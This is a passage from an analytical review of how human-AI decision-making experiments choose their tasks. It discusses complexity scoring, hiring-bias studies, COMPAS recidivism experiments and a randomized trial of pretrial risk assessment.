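The memory limit doesn't apply well to these experiments, because participants usually have the information on the screen and don't need to remember it. The bands still show that many tasks give people only a few facts. Tasks with few cues are mostly low-risk and require no special knowledge, while highly complex tasks more often resemble real professional decisions.

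Dynamic complexity is rare. Salimzadeh and colleagues report that 95% of tasks score 2 or less on it. Tasks that score above zero usually do so because participants could choose whether and when to see the AI's advice. Few tasks were like the wildfire game in the previous section, where each move changes the fires that the player faces next.

These averages seem to leave out the most extreme tasks. Salimzadeh and colleagues report that 12% of tasks have component scores between 24 and 132, but their standard deviation of 4.3 is too small for a set that includes those tasks. Including them would raise the mean to about 9 or more, at the top of the medium band. Most tasks are probably static, but the true share is likely lower than 95%, because ten of the 36 sets of scores that the researchers publish as examples have a dynamic score above 2, and ten is already about 8% of 127.

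Few researchers had considered task complexity when designing their studies. Salimzadeh and colleagues cite only three papers that did. Ziadeh and Knoche found only one study that reported complexity, and they complain that this lack of reporting makes conflicting results hard to explain. They also doubt that the usual complexity bands suit professional work, because a hospital dataset may have hundreds of variables and would still fall into the same "high" band as a task with ten.

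### What the scores leave out

Salimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not convert risk into cues or steps. In their review, making a clinical decision about a child and estimating the nutritional content of food have the same component score. They also assume that a plot takes no more steps to interpret than a table, though they suspect that a table is often easier.

Comparing component scores is also risky when tasks use different kinds of data, such as images, video and tables. The lowest component score in the review, 1, belongs to a task in which participants watch a video clip of a person and judge whether that person's attention has wandered. The clip shows a face, a posture and movements over time but counts as one piece of information, while a table with ten simple facts would score 10.

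Removing information can lower a task's component score even though it makes the decision harder. If researchers remove the number of earlier offences from a defendant's profile, for example, the score falls by one. Salimzadeh and colleagues recognize that a missing fact can make a task more difficult, but say they can't work out which facts each task needs.

The step count has a different weakness, because it mostly measures the length of the experiment. The scoring rules count each case as one step, so the reoffending experiment with 30 cases scores 30. The worked example has three steps within a single case, and counting those would give 90. For other studies, Salimzadeh and colleagues appear to count two steps per case, scoring a bail task with 50 cases at 100 and a factory inspection task with 210 questions at 420.

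Whichever way steps are counted, the results can be odd. A study of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in working clinics scores 1 for steps, while one image classification experiment scores 216, although the clinic staff did not have a simpler job. Salimzadeh and colleagues note that researchers often choose the number of cases to fit their budget. The count is still useful as a warning about fatigue, since few people decide a hundred cases in one sitting in real life, but reporting the steps per case and the number of cases separately would be clearer.

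The component score also combines the decision with the help that participants receive. Reoffending tasks in the published examples range from 8 to 132 cues, partly because researchers added different explanations and charts. The highest score comes from a study that also included loan decisions and used elaborate scatter plots. If a complex explanation leads people to make worse decisions, a reader who looks only at the score might blame the complexity of the cases. Counting the cues in the case and in the AI's assistance separately would avoid this confusion.

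### Diagnostic and prognostic tasks

Two tasks can present the same number of facts but differ in how well those facts determine the answer. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) studied this difference by comparing diagnostic and prognostic tasks. In a diagnostic task, people judge a present situation from clear and complete information, while in a prognostic task they predict a future outcome from limited or unclear information.

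This uncertainty is separate from dynamic complexity. A driver following live traffic reports has a dynamic task because the information keeps changing, though it is available at every point. Someone planning a journey for next month may look at a page that never changes, but some of the information they need doesn't exist yet.

The researchers recruited 258 people on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and asked them to choose routes that would save time and money. Participants considered four, eight or twelve features, such as traffic and weather. In the diagnostic version, they planned to leave immediately and saw exact values. In the prognostic version, they planned to leave in two weeks and saw ranges, estimates and probabilities. Each person planned three trips. For each trip, they chose a route, saw advice from an AI system and then made a final choice. The advice was wrong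 for one of the three trips.

*Living in the Age of AI* (Salimzadeh, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that includes the experiment, reports that participants' final choices were right 72% of the time in diagnostic tasks and 60% in prognostic ones. The effect of uncertainty depended on complexity. With four or eight features, people used the advice less appropriately in prognostic tasks than in diagnostic ones, but with twelve they used it more appropriately in prognostic tasks. The effect of one characteristic may therefore depend on the level of another, which is another reason to report them separately.

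However, the reversal could partly come from the design. The more complex tasks had more features that vary over time, such as weather, so adding features to the prognostic version also added uncertainty. With only three trips per person and one piece of wrong advice, the experiment also provides little evidence about how people would behave after longer experience with the system.

This distinction separates the two tasks that looked alike in the earlier table. Predicting reoffending is prognostic, while reading a cancer image is diagnostic because the patient either has the disease or doesn't. But the definitions combine two ideas, whether the answer lies in the present or the future and whether the information is complete. The trip-planning experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which one affected participants.

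Ziadeh and Knoche call tasks inferential when they concern the present but lack important information. Their example is a hospital analyst trying to explain why patients' outcomes worsened when the data don't include the general health of the population or how long patients waited before seeking help. Spotting a fake hotel review seems to be inferential too, because the review is already either genuine or fake, but its text may not contain enough evidence to tell.

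### Generating scenarios with a set complexity

Researchers testing the effect of complexity need cases that differ in little else, and these are slow to write by hand. Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, had language models write business scenarios at three levels of complexity (simple, moderate and complex) and kept 4,238 that passed automatic checks. They scored the scenarios by combining Wood's theory with three others, which cover features such as conflicting information, ambiguity, time pressure and how many elements a person must consider at once.

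Unlike Salimzadeh and colleagues, Doleh and colleagues added everything into a single score. The four theories nominally have equal weight, but because they are scored on different scales, Wood's accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the total and the most influential one for 48%. Doleh and colleagues tried other weights and found that the scenarios stayed in almost the same order.

The average scores were 16.5 for simple scenarios, 30.0 for moderate ones and 43.5 for complex ones. Some of that separation follows from the method, because the researchers specified in their prompts how many facts and steps each level should have and rejected scenarios that missed too many of the requirements. Even so, the average scenario written as complex counts as moderate, because Doleh and colleagues' cutoff for "complex" is 50.

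Five language models from different companies agreed almost perfectly when they rated 44 of the scenarios, so the ratings are consistent, but people may not find the same scenarios difficult. Doleh and colleagues collected no human ratings and did not measure how well or how quickly people solved the problems. They designed the scenarios to test the reasoning of AI systems, and Doleh has a commercial interest in a platform that uses the method.

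The main obstacle to using these scenarios in studies of AI-assisted decisions is that the more complex ones also tend to be longer. Complexity score and word count have a correlation of 0.91, or 0.86 after controlling for the three levels. If participants relied more on an AI system for the complex scenarios, researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the decisions were harder or because people were tired of reading.

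## Why researchers pick the tasks they do

Researchers seldom explain why they chose a decision task. Lai and colleagues found that papers often neither justify the choice nor indicate how far their results should generalize. Salimzadeh and colleagues found that the reasons stated in the papers they reviewed lacked depth, though they give two examples rather than a count. Van Berkel and colleagues (2021) chose a task because its domain had plenty of datasets, and Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) chose one because earlier studies had used it.

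Salimzadeh and colleagues found that many researchers choose the type of task, the number of features and the number of cases arbitrarily. They based this on what the papers report, so some researchers may have had reasons they didn't write down. For example, Salimzadeh and colleagues suggest that a long series of cases gives participants time to get to know the AI system and adjust their trust in it. But readers who don't know the reason for a choice can't tell whether the task suits the study's conclusion.

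### Datasets

An experiment needs cases, correct answers and an AI system. A good dataset provides the cases and answers, which researchers can also use to train the AI. Records of past defendants, for example, describe each person and show whether police arrested them again. Without such records, a researcher would have to collect the profiles and then wait two years for the outcomes.

Lai and colleagues conclude that dataset availability drives the choice of task. They attribute the many studies of reoffending to two popular datasets. One is COMPAS, which the news organization ProPublica compiled to investigate a risk-scoring tool of that name, and the other comes from ICPSR, an archive of social science data. Lai and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of tasks and did not ask researchers about their motives. ProPublica's investigation also made reoffending scores controversial,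 which could have attracted researchers by itself. By comparison, hiring also caused public concern but had few datasets, and few researchers studied it.

A dataset also influences the details of a task. Salimzadeh and colleagues note that participants mostly see whatever features the AI was trained on, even though some are irrelevant to the decision and others can mislead. The dataset may also supply the question, as with the $50,000 threshold in income tasks. Lai and colleagues suspect that datasets also explain why some researchers use emulation tasks, such as answering questions about pictures, where people need little help. Computer scientists had already built large test sets for these tasks to measure AI systems. Lai and colleagues would prefer researchers to find out what help decision-makers need and then create datasets for those decisions.

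### Precedent, cost and crowd workers

Reusing a task from earlier studies saves work, and reviewers are unlikely to object. But if the first team chose the task for its dataset, later teams inherit that choice without examining it. Eckhardt and colleagues found no clear guidance on how to study reliance on AI, and worry that researchers will similarly copy unsound methods.

Money and time limit what researchers can do even when they have a better task in mind. According to Salimzadeh and colleagues, researchers fit the number of cases to their budget, and those who need experts often settle for fewer participants. Building an AI system is another expense, which researchers avoided in eleven papers in the catalogue by Lai and colleagues by using a simulated AI.

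Crowd workers cost less than experts, but researchers have to fit the task to them. Salimzadeh and colleagues describe researchers simplifying the real task, inventing one, or switching to one that crowd workers know from everyday life. One study they cite used quality control in an imaginary drinking-glass factory, and another asked about the nutritional content of food. Researchers can then recruit hundreds of people who understand the question. However, they have chosen the task to suit untrained participants, when the research question should have determined both the task and the participants.

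### The hiring gap

The 2021 catalogue had little on hiring, although the subject was already controversial. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, trace much of the interest in biased hiring tools to 2018, when it emerged that an internal tool at Amazon had discriminated against female applicants. Some researchers did study hiring early on. Salimzadeh and colleagues' example tasks include one paper on job applications, from 2019, compared with five on reoffending. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) is another early hiring experiment.

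Employers hold the data that hiring studies need and have good reasons not to share it. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the 2025 experiment, cites privacy and says that "getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible." Employers' records, like lenders', would also lack outcomes for rejected applicants.

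Some collections of résumés are public. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) took résumés from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets, and gave each one different names to test language models for bias. But the example it prints has only a job category and some facts about the candidate, not whether anyone hired them or how well they did. Researchers can use that information to test whether a model treats two names differently, but not to determine which recommendations were wrong.

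Wilson and colleagues made their own résumés because existing datasets didn't cover the occupations they wanted. They decided against copying profiles from sites such as LinkedIn because of privacy and the sites' rules. They had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each of 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to usher, and asked 40 people to rate them. For each occupation they kept the four with the most similar ratings, then added names and club memberships that suggested the candidate's race.

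The main experiment had 528 participants with usable data, all recruited online in the United States. In each trial they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants did one trial without AI and three with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the average preferences of three real language models.

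Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse. For high-status jobs, participants working without AI chose a white majority 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white ones. When the AI moderately favored white or non-white candidates, the figures were 75% and 25%, respectively.

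These are percentages of shortlists, not candidates, so they make the effect on applicants look larger than it was. A majority-white shortlist has two white candidates out of three, so the rise from 49% to 90% increased the white share of interview places from about 50% to about 63%. That is still a large effect for equally qualified candidates.

Wilson and colleagues based their results on 1,526 of 2,300 trials. They dropped 345 because participants had picked the unqualified candidate and 429 because of an error in how often the AI recommended each group. Participants came from the general public. Their hiring experience did not significantly predict their choices, but the researchers still call for studies of experienced recruiters.

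The design can't measure overreliance as most of the field defines it. The four main candidates were about equally good, so none of the AI's recommendations was wrong in the sense of favouring a worse one. The bias is visible only across many recommendations. The experiment is well suited to showing that biased advice changes whom people choose, but not whether they accept advice that leads to a bad hire.

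In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) got a ground truth by paying 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game about repaying money. The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. The human resources staff chose whom to "hire" from 12 pairs of applicants and earned more if the person they hired had done more sums.

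The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' hiring experiment made little use of the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Wilson and colleagues found that people followed the AI closely in their hiring experiment, but the two studies measured different things, and differences between their tasks could explain the contrast. Wilson and colleagues' candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues' applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and participants had stated their own preferences beforehand. In follow-up sessions, some participants also questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the AI's recommendations. Skill at adding numbers is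 also a narrow measure of a good employee.

The hiring gap is smaller than it was in 2021, mostly because researchers have made their own material or worked with companies. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruiters, an AI system and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform, and still describes comparisons of the fairness of the three as scarce. In *Better Together* (2025), candidates shortlisted through AI interviews passed the final interview at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than those shortlisted from résumés. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026), a registered randomized trial, will also track how employees perform at work. Such field studies have better outcome measures than laboratory studies, but they are hard to repeat without a willing employer.

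### What convenience is good for

Shared datasets make disagreements between studies easier to resolve. If two teams use the same defendants and ask the same question but reach opposite conclusions about explanations, the cases can't be the cause, so the teams can look for differences in the explanations or the participants. Salimzadeh and colleagues found that studies of reoffending and of loans often draw on similar data while varying the explanations. Even with a shared dataset, though, the question could account for the disagreement if one team asks about any new arrest and another about violent crime.

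A familiar task also makes it easier to change one feature of the AI's advice and keep everything else the same, because researchers already know roughly how well people do alone and which instructions confuse them. Invented tasks and simulated AI give researchers even more control. In one jellybean-counting study in the 2021 catalogue, the researchers used a simulated AI and set the accuracy of its advice directly, which would be much harder with a real medical system. But Lai and colleagues warn that results may not be valid if the simulated AI behaves unlike a real one.

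Convenient tasks also make replication affordable. Wilson and colleagues paid each of their 575 participants $8.65, or about $5,000 in total. Another team could afford to repeat that experiment, but would struggle to do the same with 575 radiologists.

Researchers who reproduce a result many times on one dataset may come to think of it as a general fact about people and AI. Repetition guards against chance and mistakes, but it can't show whether the result depends on some peculiarity of the dataset. To find that out, researchers need to use a different task or a sample of many tasks.

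### What a justification should show

Lai and colleagues ask researchers to explain why a task suits their research question and whether the participants and measures suit the task. A proper justification needs to cover four points.

The choice of task depends on the claim being tested. "Explanations help" is too vague to guide that choice. The claim that AI advice can lead people to abandon right answers is more precise, and it only concerns whether this can happen, so researchers can test it with almost any task that has a right answer, including counting jellybeans. Testing whether AI advice leads radiologists to miss tumours requires radiologists and scans.

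To support a claim about overreliance, researchers need a task with advice they can show to be wrong, while for a claim about trust they arguably need participants who have something to lose. They should justify their choice of task by naming the property their claim depends on and giving evidence that the task has it, such as a pilot study showing that participants can sometimes spot the AI's errors.

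If researchers use crowd workers in place of judges, they should either explain why judges would react the same way or limit their conclusion to people without legal training.

When a study task leaves out parts of the real decision, explaining how each omission might change the result is more useful than only listing the omissions. For example, participants who face no consequences may accept AI advice more readily than professionals who have to answer for their mistakes. In that case, the study would overstate how much professionals over-rely on it.

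### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether confidence scores reduce recruiters' overreliance on AI, that is, whether recruiters accept fewer wrong recommendations when they see the AI's estimate of how likely each one is to be right. The test requires a known right answer, scores that tend to be lower when the AI is wrong, and participants who know enough to make good use of a low score. The researcher is considering three tasks.

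| | Recidivism data | Census income data | Constructed résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim the task can test | Scores reduce overreliance in predicting reoffending | Scores reduce overreliance in guessing incomes | Scores reduce overreliance in screening applicants |
| Known right answer | Yes, from arrest records | Yes, from census records | Only if the researcher builds one in |
| Fit with recruiters' work | Poor | Partial: familiar facts, unfamiliar question | Good |
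| What it leaves out | Everything specific to hiring | Job requirements and rival candidates | Interviews, employers' policies and later performance |

The recidivism data would be the quickest to use because it comes with outcomes, and a model trained on it can produce real confidence scores. But recruiters have no special knowledge of defendants. If they ignored a low confidence score, it might be because they had no better judgment to fall back on, which wouldn't be true when they read a résumé. The researcher could still justify this task for a narrower claim about people making unfamiliar predictions.

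Predicting income from census data is only superficially similar to hiring. Participants see a person's age, education and occupation, but they judge whether that person earns more than $50,000, not whether they suit a particular job. The data also records sex and race, so a participant who assumes that women earn less will often be marked right, even though a recruiter who applied the same assumption to applicants would be discriminating.

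Constructed résumés fit the claim best but take the most work, mainly because the researcher has to create right answers, which equally qualified candidates don't provide. The researcher can write a job description with firm requirements, such as a nursing licence, and include some résumés that don't meet them, so that recommending one of those candidates is clearly a mistake. *The Role of Information about Worker Skills in Hiring Decisions* (Brouard, Oberti and Rathelot, 2026) offers a model for the format, in which each professional recruiter rates 20 artificial CVs tailored to the occupation they hire for.

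The researcher also has to set the AI's confidence scores, and could easily make them too helpful. If every wrong recommendation has a low score and every right one a high score, recruiters only need to follow the scores. Suppose instead that each recruiter judges 20 applicants and gets a yes-or-no recommendation for each. Ten recommendations have a score of 90%, and nine of those are right. The other ten have a score of 70%, and seven of those are right. The AI is then right 16 times out of 20, and its scores match how often it is right.

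A recruiter who accepts all 20 recommendations gets 80% of the decisions right and accepts all four wrong recommendations. A recruiter who rejects every recommendation with a 70% score accepts only one of the four wrong ones, so overreliance falls from 100% to 25%. But this recruiter also rejects seven right recommendations and gets only 12 of the 20 decisions (60%) right. The scores would have reduced overreliance but made hiring decisions worse, so the researcher should also measure underreliance and accuracy, even though neither is part of the original claim.

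Researchers can find recruiters to take part in studies. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) used Prolific to recruit 1,725 professionals who had made hiring decisions. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) required human resources staff to answer at least three of five questions about their field correctly. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, recommends including a group that works without AI, a group that sees its predictions, and a group that sees its predictions with a rationale. In a study of résumé screening, the researcher would compare recruiters who see only the résumés with those who also see AI recommendations, either with or without confidence scores.

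Even the résumé task would leave out some of what guides real hiring. In Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A recruiter who has to explain every override to a manager may accept a recommendation despite its low confidence score, so an experiment without a manager could overstate how much confidence scores help.

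## Criminal justice tasks

Predicting reoffending is the most common law and civic task in the catalogue by Lai and colleagues. Much of the interest in it dates from ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, including how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and COMPAS turns the answers into risk scores from 1 (lowest) to 10.

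ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of over 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly rated higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk almost twice as often as Black ones. Researchers still dispute how biased COMPAS is, but many have used ProPublica's data. One well-known experiment began when Julia Dressel, a student at Dartmouth College, read the ProPublica story and took it to Hany Farid, a computer science professor there, according to Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*.

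### One label, several tasks

Lai and colleagues list several variations on the usual yes-or-no question about whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Some researchers ask only about violent crime, and others drop the time limit. In one bail task, participants choose among four outcomes: the defendant stays out of trouble, misses a court date, commits a non-violent crime or commits a violent one. In another, they predict whether the defendant was released on bail. This is an emulation task because the ground truth is a judge's decision.

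In two papers, Ben Green and Yiling Chen ask participants to estimate the probability that a defendant will be arrested or miss a court date before trial, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Lai and colleagues also list both papers under violent rearrest, apparently by mistake, which suggests that even careful readers can confuse the versions of the task.

Some outcomes are much more common than others. The two-year rates below come from *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020). The pretrial rates come from *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), which used federal records on felony defendants in large counties.

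| Outcome | Share of defendants | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest within two years | 48% | 52% |
| Arrest for a violent crime within two years | 11% | 89% |
| Arrest before trial | 15% | 85% |
| Missed court date before trial | 20% | 80% |
| Either of the two pretrial outcomes | 30% | 70% |

An accuracy of 75% would be impressive for the first outcome, but for the second it would be worse than answering "no" for every profile. The outcomes also suit different legal decisions. A judge setting bail needs to know what may happen before the trial, not over two years, and in New York the judge must by law consider only the risk of a missed court date.

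### Crowd workers against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than untrained people. Bansak (2018) describes the procedure in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, a reanalysis of their data. Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants from the Broward County data. Each crowd worker read 50 profiles with the defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, predicted yes or no whether each defendant would reoffend, and immediately learned whether the prediction was right. Twenty people judged each defendant, and a second group of workers did the same task with race added to the profiles.

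In Dressel and Farid's study, individual participants were right 62% of the time on average (range 38% to 80%), and COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time. When the researchers took the majority answer for each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, which Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) calls statistically the same as COMPAS. But judges usually decide alone, and Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, object that the crowd matched COMPAS only because the researchers pooled its answers.

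The participants had no AI advice, so the experiment compares people alone with the AI alone. Its results can still be used to estimate how much good advice-taking could achieve. The majority answer and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of defendants. Given their separate accuracies, both must have been right on about 51% of defendants and both wrong on about 18%, with exactly one of them right on the remaining 31%. Someone who always knew which one to believe would therefore be right on about 81%.

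Bansak argues that the comparison was too generous to the crowd, because courts use risk scores as probabilities rather than as yes-or-no answers. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people given a 70% risk reoffend. Bansak treated the share of participants who answered "yes" as the crowd's probability and found it less well calibrated than the output of two statistical models. The crowd's figures were too often close to 0% or 100%. The yes-or-no format probably explains some of this. If 20 people think a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 will answer "yes", and the crowd's "probability" will be 100%.

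Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 crowd workers, who gave probabilities on a 30-point scale. They randomly assigned some participants to receive no feedback, and added violent rearrest as an outcome and two other datasets. They got the following accuracies for the Broward County defendants.

| Outcome | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Researchers' own model |
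|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Violent arrest | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The first row reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. In the second row, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS. They greatly overestimated how many defendants would commit violent crimes, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the true rate. People who got feedback learned to predict violence less often. Judges rarely get such feedback, and may never learn what became of the people they sentenced.

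Always answering "no" would match COMPAS's 89%, so Lin and colleagues also measured how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk. In the other two datasets, they could give participants ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The extra facts barely helped people but improved the ranking by the researchers' own model. In one of these datasets, the half of the defendants that participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who returned to prison, compared with 80% for the model's riskiest half and 50% for a random half.

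Lin and colleagues' experiment shows that Dressel and Farid's result depended on their version of the task. The effect of the reoffending rate by itself is less clear, because Lin and colleagues changed the rate only by changing the question or the population. People may find violence harder to predict for reasons other than its rate. The extra facts were also all relevant to risk, whereas a real case file contains much that is irrelevant or misleading.

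### Risk scores as advice

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen studied what people do with a risk score when they have one. They trained their own model on five facts about each defendant and recruited 554 crowd workers, who each judged 25 defendants. One group saw only the profiles, and the other also saw the model's estimate. Green and Chen paid participants according to the Brier score, which they calculate as

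$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 if the defendant was arrested or missed court and 0 otherwise. Someone who predicts 70% for a defendant who then misses court scores 0.91. If the defendant stays out of trouble, they score 0.51.

Participants averaged 0.756 without the model's estimates and 0.786 with them. The estimates therefore improved their performance (augmentation), but participants still did not beat the model alone, which scored 0.807 (no synergy). Participants were also poor at judging their own performance, and the more confident ones tended to do slightly worse.

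When the model's estimate was higher than the average prediction of people without it, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants but 54% for white ones. The model raised predicted risk only slightly more for Black defendants, by an average of 7.5 percentage points compared with 6.3 for white ones. This gap was statistically significant when Green and Chen analysed every prediction separately, but not when they compared averages for each defendant.

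*Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) contrasts Green and Chen's result with Dressel and Farid's finding that race did not influence people's predictions. The two results are compatible because Dressel and Farid varied whether participants saw a defendant's race, while Green and Chen always showed it and varied whether participants saw a risk estimate. Dressel and Farid's participants also judged Black and white defendants differently overall, even when they weren't shown race. They could still see criminal records, which differ on average between the two groups.

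Green and Chen's other experiment compared pretrial predictions with predictions of loan defaults. The pretrial task had 1,156 participants and the loan task had 732, and each participant judged 40 cases. For each way of giving advice, the table shows how much of the gap between unaided people and the model it closed.

| How participants got the advice | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| The model's estimate alongside the profile | 46% | 68% |
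| The estimate after a first prediction | 60% | 82% |
| The estimate alongside the profile, then the true outcome after each answer | 1% | 33% |

The ranking was similar in both tasks, which suggests that some effects of presentation don't depend on the subject matter. Green and Chen also found that explaining the model's estimates did not improve accuracy in either task. But when given explanations, people followed the model's better estimates more closely than its worse ones in the loan task, and did the opposite in the pretrial task. The similarities also come from two tasks with the same format, in which participants read a few facts and gave a probability on the same scale.

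Feedback made participants less accurate in Green and Chen's experiment, although it had helped in Lin and colleagues'. Green and Chen noticed that many participants began to answer 0% or 100% after seeing their first outcome, which was necessarily yes or no. The Brier score penalises this overconfidence. If a defendant has a 70% chance of missing court, an answer of 70% scores 0.79 on average, while 100% scores 0.70. Lin and colleagues' main measure counted only whether an answer was on the right side of 50%, so both answers would have scored the same. Participants may therefore have behaved similarly in the two studies but been scored differently.

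### A randomized trial in court

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they believe is the first randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' real decisions. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal history to rate their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A separate formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail. A signature bond lets the person go free on a signed promise to return, while cash bail requires them to deposit money first.

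Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Among the 1,891 cases analyzed from the trial's first year, the judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the PSA and 705 of 948 with it, or about 75% of each group.

The PSA did affect some decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge did not see the PSA and 75.5% when the judge did. So the PSA changed which people had to pay cash bail more than it changed how many had to. The judge still rejected 162 of the 335 cash bail recommendations they saw.

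It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. The judge can err by releasing someone on a signature bond who then misses court or commits a crime, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Court records show the first error but not the second, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

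Ben-Michael and colleagues get around it by comparing the two groups. Let $s$ be the share of all arrestees who would behave well if released on a signature bond, and $g$ the share who received a signature bond and did behave well. The share who had to pay cash bail needlessly is then $s - g$. Nobody knows $s$, but it should be about the same in both groups because chance decided which cases came with the PSA. The difference in needless bail is therefore

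$$(s - g_{\text{with}}) - (s - g_{\text{without}}) = g_{\text{without}} - g_{\text{with}}$$

and $s$ drops out. The counts that Imai and colleagues published show how this works for missed court dates. Without the PSA, 51.6% of arrestees received a signature bond and came to court, compared with 51.1% with it, so needless bail was about 0.6 percentage points more common with the PSA. The share who received a signature bond and missed court was 23.1% without it and 23.3% with it, a rise of 0.2 points. Altogether, the judge made about 0.8 points more errors with the PSA.

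That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and a more sophisticated analysis, also found no significant effect on the judge's accuracy. But a rough calculation from the published counts gives a margin of error of about seven points in either direction, so the PSA could have been modestly helpful or harmful. Both papers use interim data, and the update changed the share of people who missed court from 29% in the first paper to 18% in the second.

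Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that replacing the judge with the recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail and, for violent crime, more errors overall. This result is not directly comparable with Green and Chen's finding that the model beat people, because Green and Chen scored probabilities, while the Dane County study scored a recommendation that depends on how much risk local officials will accept. The recommendation favoured cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A rule this strict will produce more needless bail even if the risk ratings behind it are good.

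Which system is better therefore depends on how bad each error is. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues prefer the judge's decisions if one needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one missed violent offence. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better only if one needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court date.

### Why the courtroom results differ

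Participants in the laboratory task predict what a defendant will do, while a judge decides what should happen to the defendant. A judge may agree that someone has a 30% chance of missing court and still release them, because the law treats jail before trial as something to avoid. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) argue that better predictions may therefore not lead to better decisions. A risk score could make people focus on risk at the expense of other values, and an experiment that pays only for accurate predictions can't detect this.

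Judges also know more about the case. In Dane County, the judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details of the crime. This information could explain why the judge often rejected the PSA's recommendation, and some rejections may have been sensible. However, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear evidence that seeing the PSA helped the judge override it correctly.

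Some real decisions resemble a profile-based experiment much more than a hearing in Wisconsin does. *Triage Score* (2026) describes another randomized trial of the PSA, in Utah, where judges make the first release decision without a hearing. They log into an online system and read the charges, the police account, any criminal history they choose to look up and, in some cases, the PSA.

Field trials can underestimate the effect of a risk score when the same judge decides cases with and without it, because the judge may learn from the score and make better decisions in the cases without it. In Green and Chen's comparison of pretrial and loan decisions, people who saw the model's estimate after each first prediction gradually made better first predictions in the pretrial task. Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai and colleagues tested for such carry-over with the PSA and found none, but that the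 test may have been too weak to detect it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulated judges and the Dane County data to examine how judges' biases could distort the trial's estimates.

Other evidence also suggests that judges often ignore risk scores. Green and Chen report that after Kentucky required their use in 2011, the rate of immediate release without money bail rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back, even though the tool recommended it for 90% of defendants. Judges could still learn from better predictions. Courthouse News reports Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

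### Arrest records as ground truth

Dressel and Farid asked participants whether a defendant would commit another crime, but scored their answers against arrest records. A defendant who reoffends without getting caught therefore counts as not reoffending, and one who is arrested for a crime they didn't commit counts as a reoffender.

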